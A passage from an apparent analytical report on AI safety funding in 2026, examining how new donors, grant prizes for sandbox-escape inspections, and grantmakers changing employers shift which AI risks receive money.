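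Two smaller commitments relate more directly to the incident. Tallinn's fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, including its escape from the sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. The prize does not appear in the *Bulletin*'s July edition, so the fund probably announced it after the break-in. In September Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, offered $5 million for safety research and listed sandbox escape among its interests. The two offers total $10 million to $25 million, about 1% of what the *Bulletin*'s funders expected to give in 2026.

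In October the chip maker Nvidia committed computing time, which it also sells, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued the gift at $250 million over five years. At that valuation, it would add $50 million a year, more than Tallinn gives through his fund.

Not all the work on agents was a reaction to the break-in. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems. Their call closed in early August, within weeks of the break-in, so they had probably designed it beforehand.

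Some grants made in response to the break-in may not be public yet. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field, finds that money and research attention seldom move together and that one tends to follow the other by years. If so, the break-in's effect on which risks get funded will be easier to see in 2028 than in 2026.

### Money that came or went with one donor

The case that new donors caused the shift is strongest for jobs. The *Bulletin*'s funders had largely left the subject alone, and then the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic announced $450 million for it within a year. People had argued for decades about whether machines destroy jobs, and the argument gained force as models improved, but the older safety donors saw the same models and put their money elsewhere. Humanity AI had taken an interest in workers earlier, so the new donors were not the only ones interested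 in the subject, but they had much more money.

Digital minds research is the other clear case. It lost Good Ventures as a donor in 2024 and gained the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures a year later, but the sums were too small to affect the totals.

Astralis, a pooled fund with well over a dozen donors, pays for AI safety groups in Asia and Europe and for cooperation with China. Growing to about $100 million a year would add a lot of money to work that it calls neglected. Astralis is a weaker case because it publishes no list of grants by region and names only a few grantees, so it is unclear how much the same groups received before.

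Promised or recommended funding can also fail to arrive. The Navigation Fund announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but the *Bulletin* found no sign that it had, and the promise is no longer on the fund's website. In October 2026 Tallinn's fund withdrew the rest of a recommended grant to one alignment researcher because of his public statements, without disputing the value of his research. The donor's tolerance for controversy decided that grant, as it did for some of the work that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024.

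In the 2026 round of Tallinn's fund, the organisers expected the Freedom Track's evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the evaluators directed $31.2 million, more than those in any other track. A year earlier that track had strongly favoured MIRI and given SecureBio nothing. The organisers later acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators. Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder roughly doubled the money available, but the published totals do not show whose preferences led to so much of it going to one track.

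### Donors persuaded before they were rich

The formula counts a new donor's priorities as part of the change of donor, but that person may have the money because of an old argument about AI risk. Suppose a field spends $100 million, 30% of it on misalignment. A new donor adds $100 million and gives half of it to misalignment, because an argument about the subject worried her ten years ago and led her to join the AI company where she made her fortune. The overall share rises to 40%, and the formula gives a donor effect of 10 points. If the same fortune had gone to someone from another industry who gave 10% of it to misalignment, the share would have fallen to 20%. The 20-point difference between the two outcomes is due to the argument that led her to join the company.

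Nobody can observe what that other person would have given, but donors whose money comes from elsewhere offer a partial comparison. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. His fund, Astralis, covers subjects including loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the concentration of power. It refuses money from large AI companies and their employees, but pays for work that most safety donors would recognise. This overlap suggests that the arguments donors share influence their choices more than owning shares in AI companies does. But these donors had to be interested in AI safety before they set up a fund for it, so they too are a group selected for accepting those arguments.

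Selection does not guarantee that a donor acts on the original argument. Fear of dangerous AI helped inspire OpenAI in 2015, yet the foundation that now holds shares in it has announced far more funding for jobs than for alignment. A foundation's board and staff may not share the beliefs of the people who created its wealth, whereas a founder who gives away her own shares can follow her own convictions.

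The earlier donors also helped create some of the new ones, through choices they made because they worried about AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy once made a grant to OpenAI.

### Grantmakers who change employers

A donor's priorities can change when it hires someone. Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, would move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Since the budget is about $1 billion, one recruit could direct 3% to 10% of its AI grants. If that person specialises in protecting AI models from theft, security's share could rise by several percentage points without a new donor or anyone deciding that theft had become more dangerous.

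One experienced evaluator doubted that staff were so scarce. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that Tallinn's part-time evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want other donors, may already have a grant on the way, or may have further plans that fall below his organisation's standard. He added that his new staff would spend most of their time planning and finding founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes longer than answering applications. This work gives a grantmaker's own judgement more influence over which risks get funded, because there are no applications to choose from.

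People also carry their experience from one funder to another:

- Nick Beckstead worked on grants at Open Philanthropy before he led the Future Fund.
- Jacob Trefethen moved from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, where he runs the work on disease.
- Michael Belinsky led Schmidt Sciences' programme on AI safety science and left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.
- Ajeya Cotra left Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now advises the Schmidt programme, together with JueYan Zhang, who runs a safety fund of his own.
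- Caleb Parikh helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund. After it closed in August 2026 he became an adviser to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

One funder closed and two opened in the summer of 2026, but many of the same people judge the applications. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and several of the old fund's managers planned to keep making grants elsewhere.

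Belinsky's move from Schmidt Sciences to the OpenAI Foundation could show how much an individual grantmaker affects what gets funded. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and had no call for AI safety proposals open. If the OpenAI Foundation starts funding the university research he used to support, and Schmidt Sciences funds less of it, the funding probably depended on his priorities. If Schmidt Sciences continues as before, its own interest in the subject mattered more than his.

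Even that comparison has a weakness, since a foundation may hire someone because it has already decided to fund their subject. The OpenAI Foundation was advertising for a programme officer for model safety at the same time. One would need to know whether its plans for alignment research came before his appointment. The foundation has also not yet named the recipients of its resilience grants.
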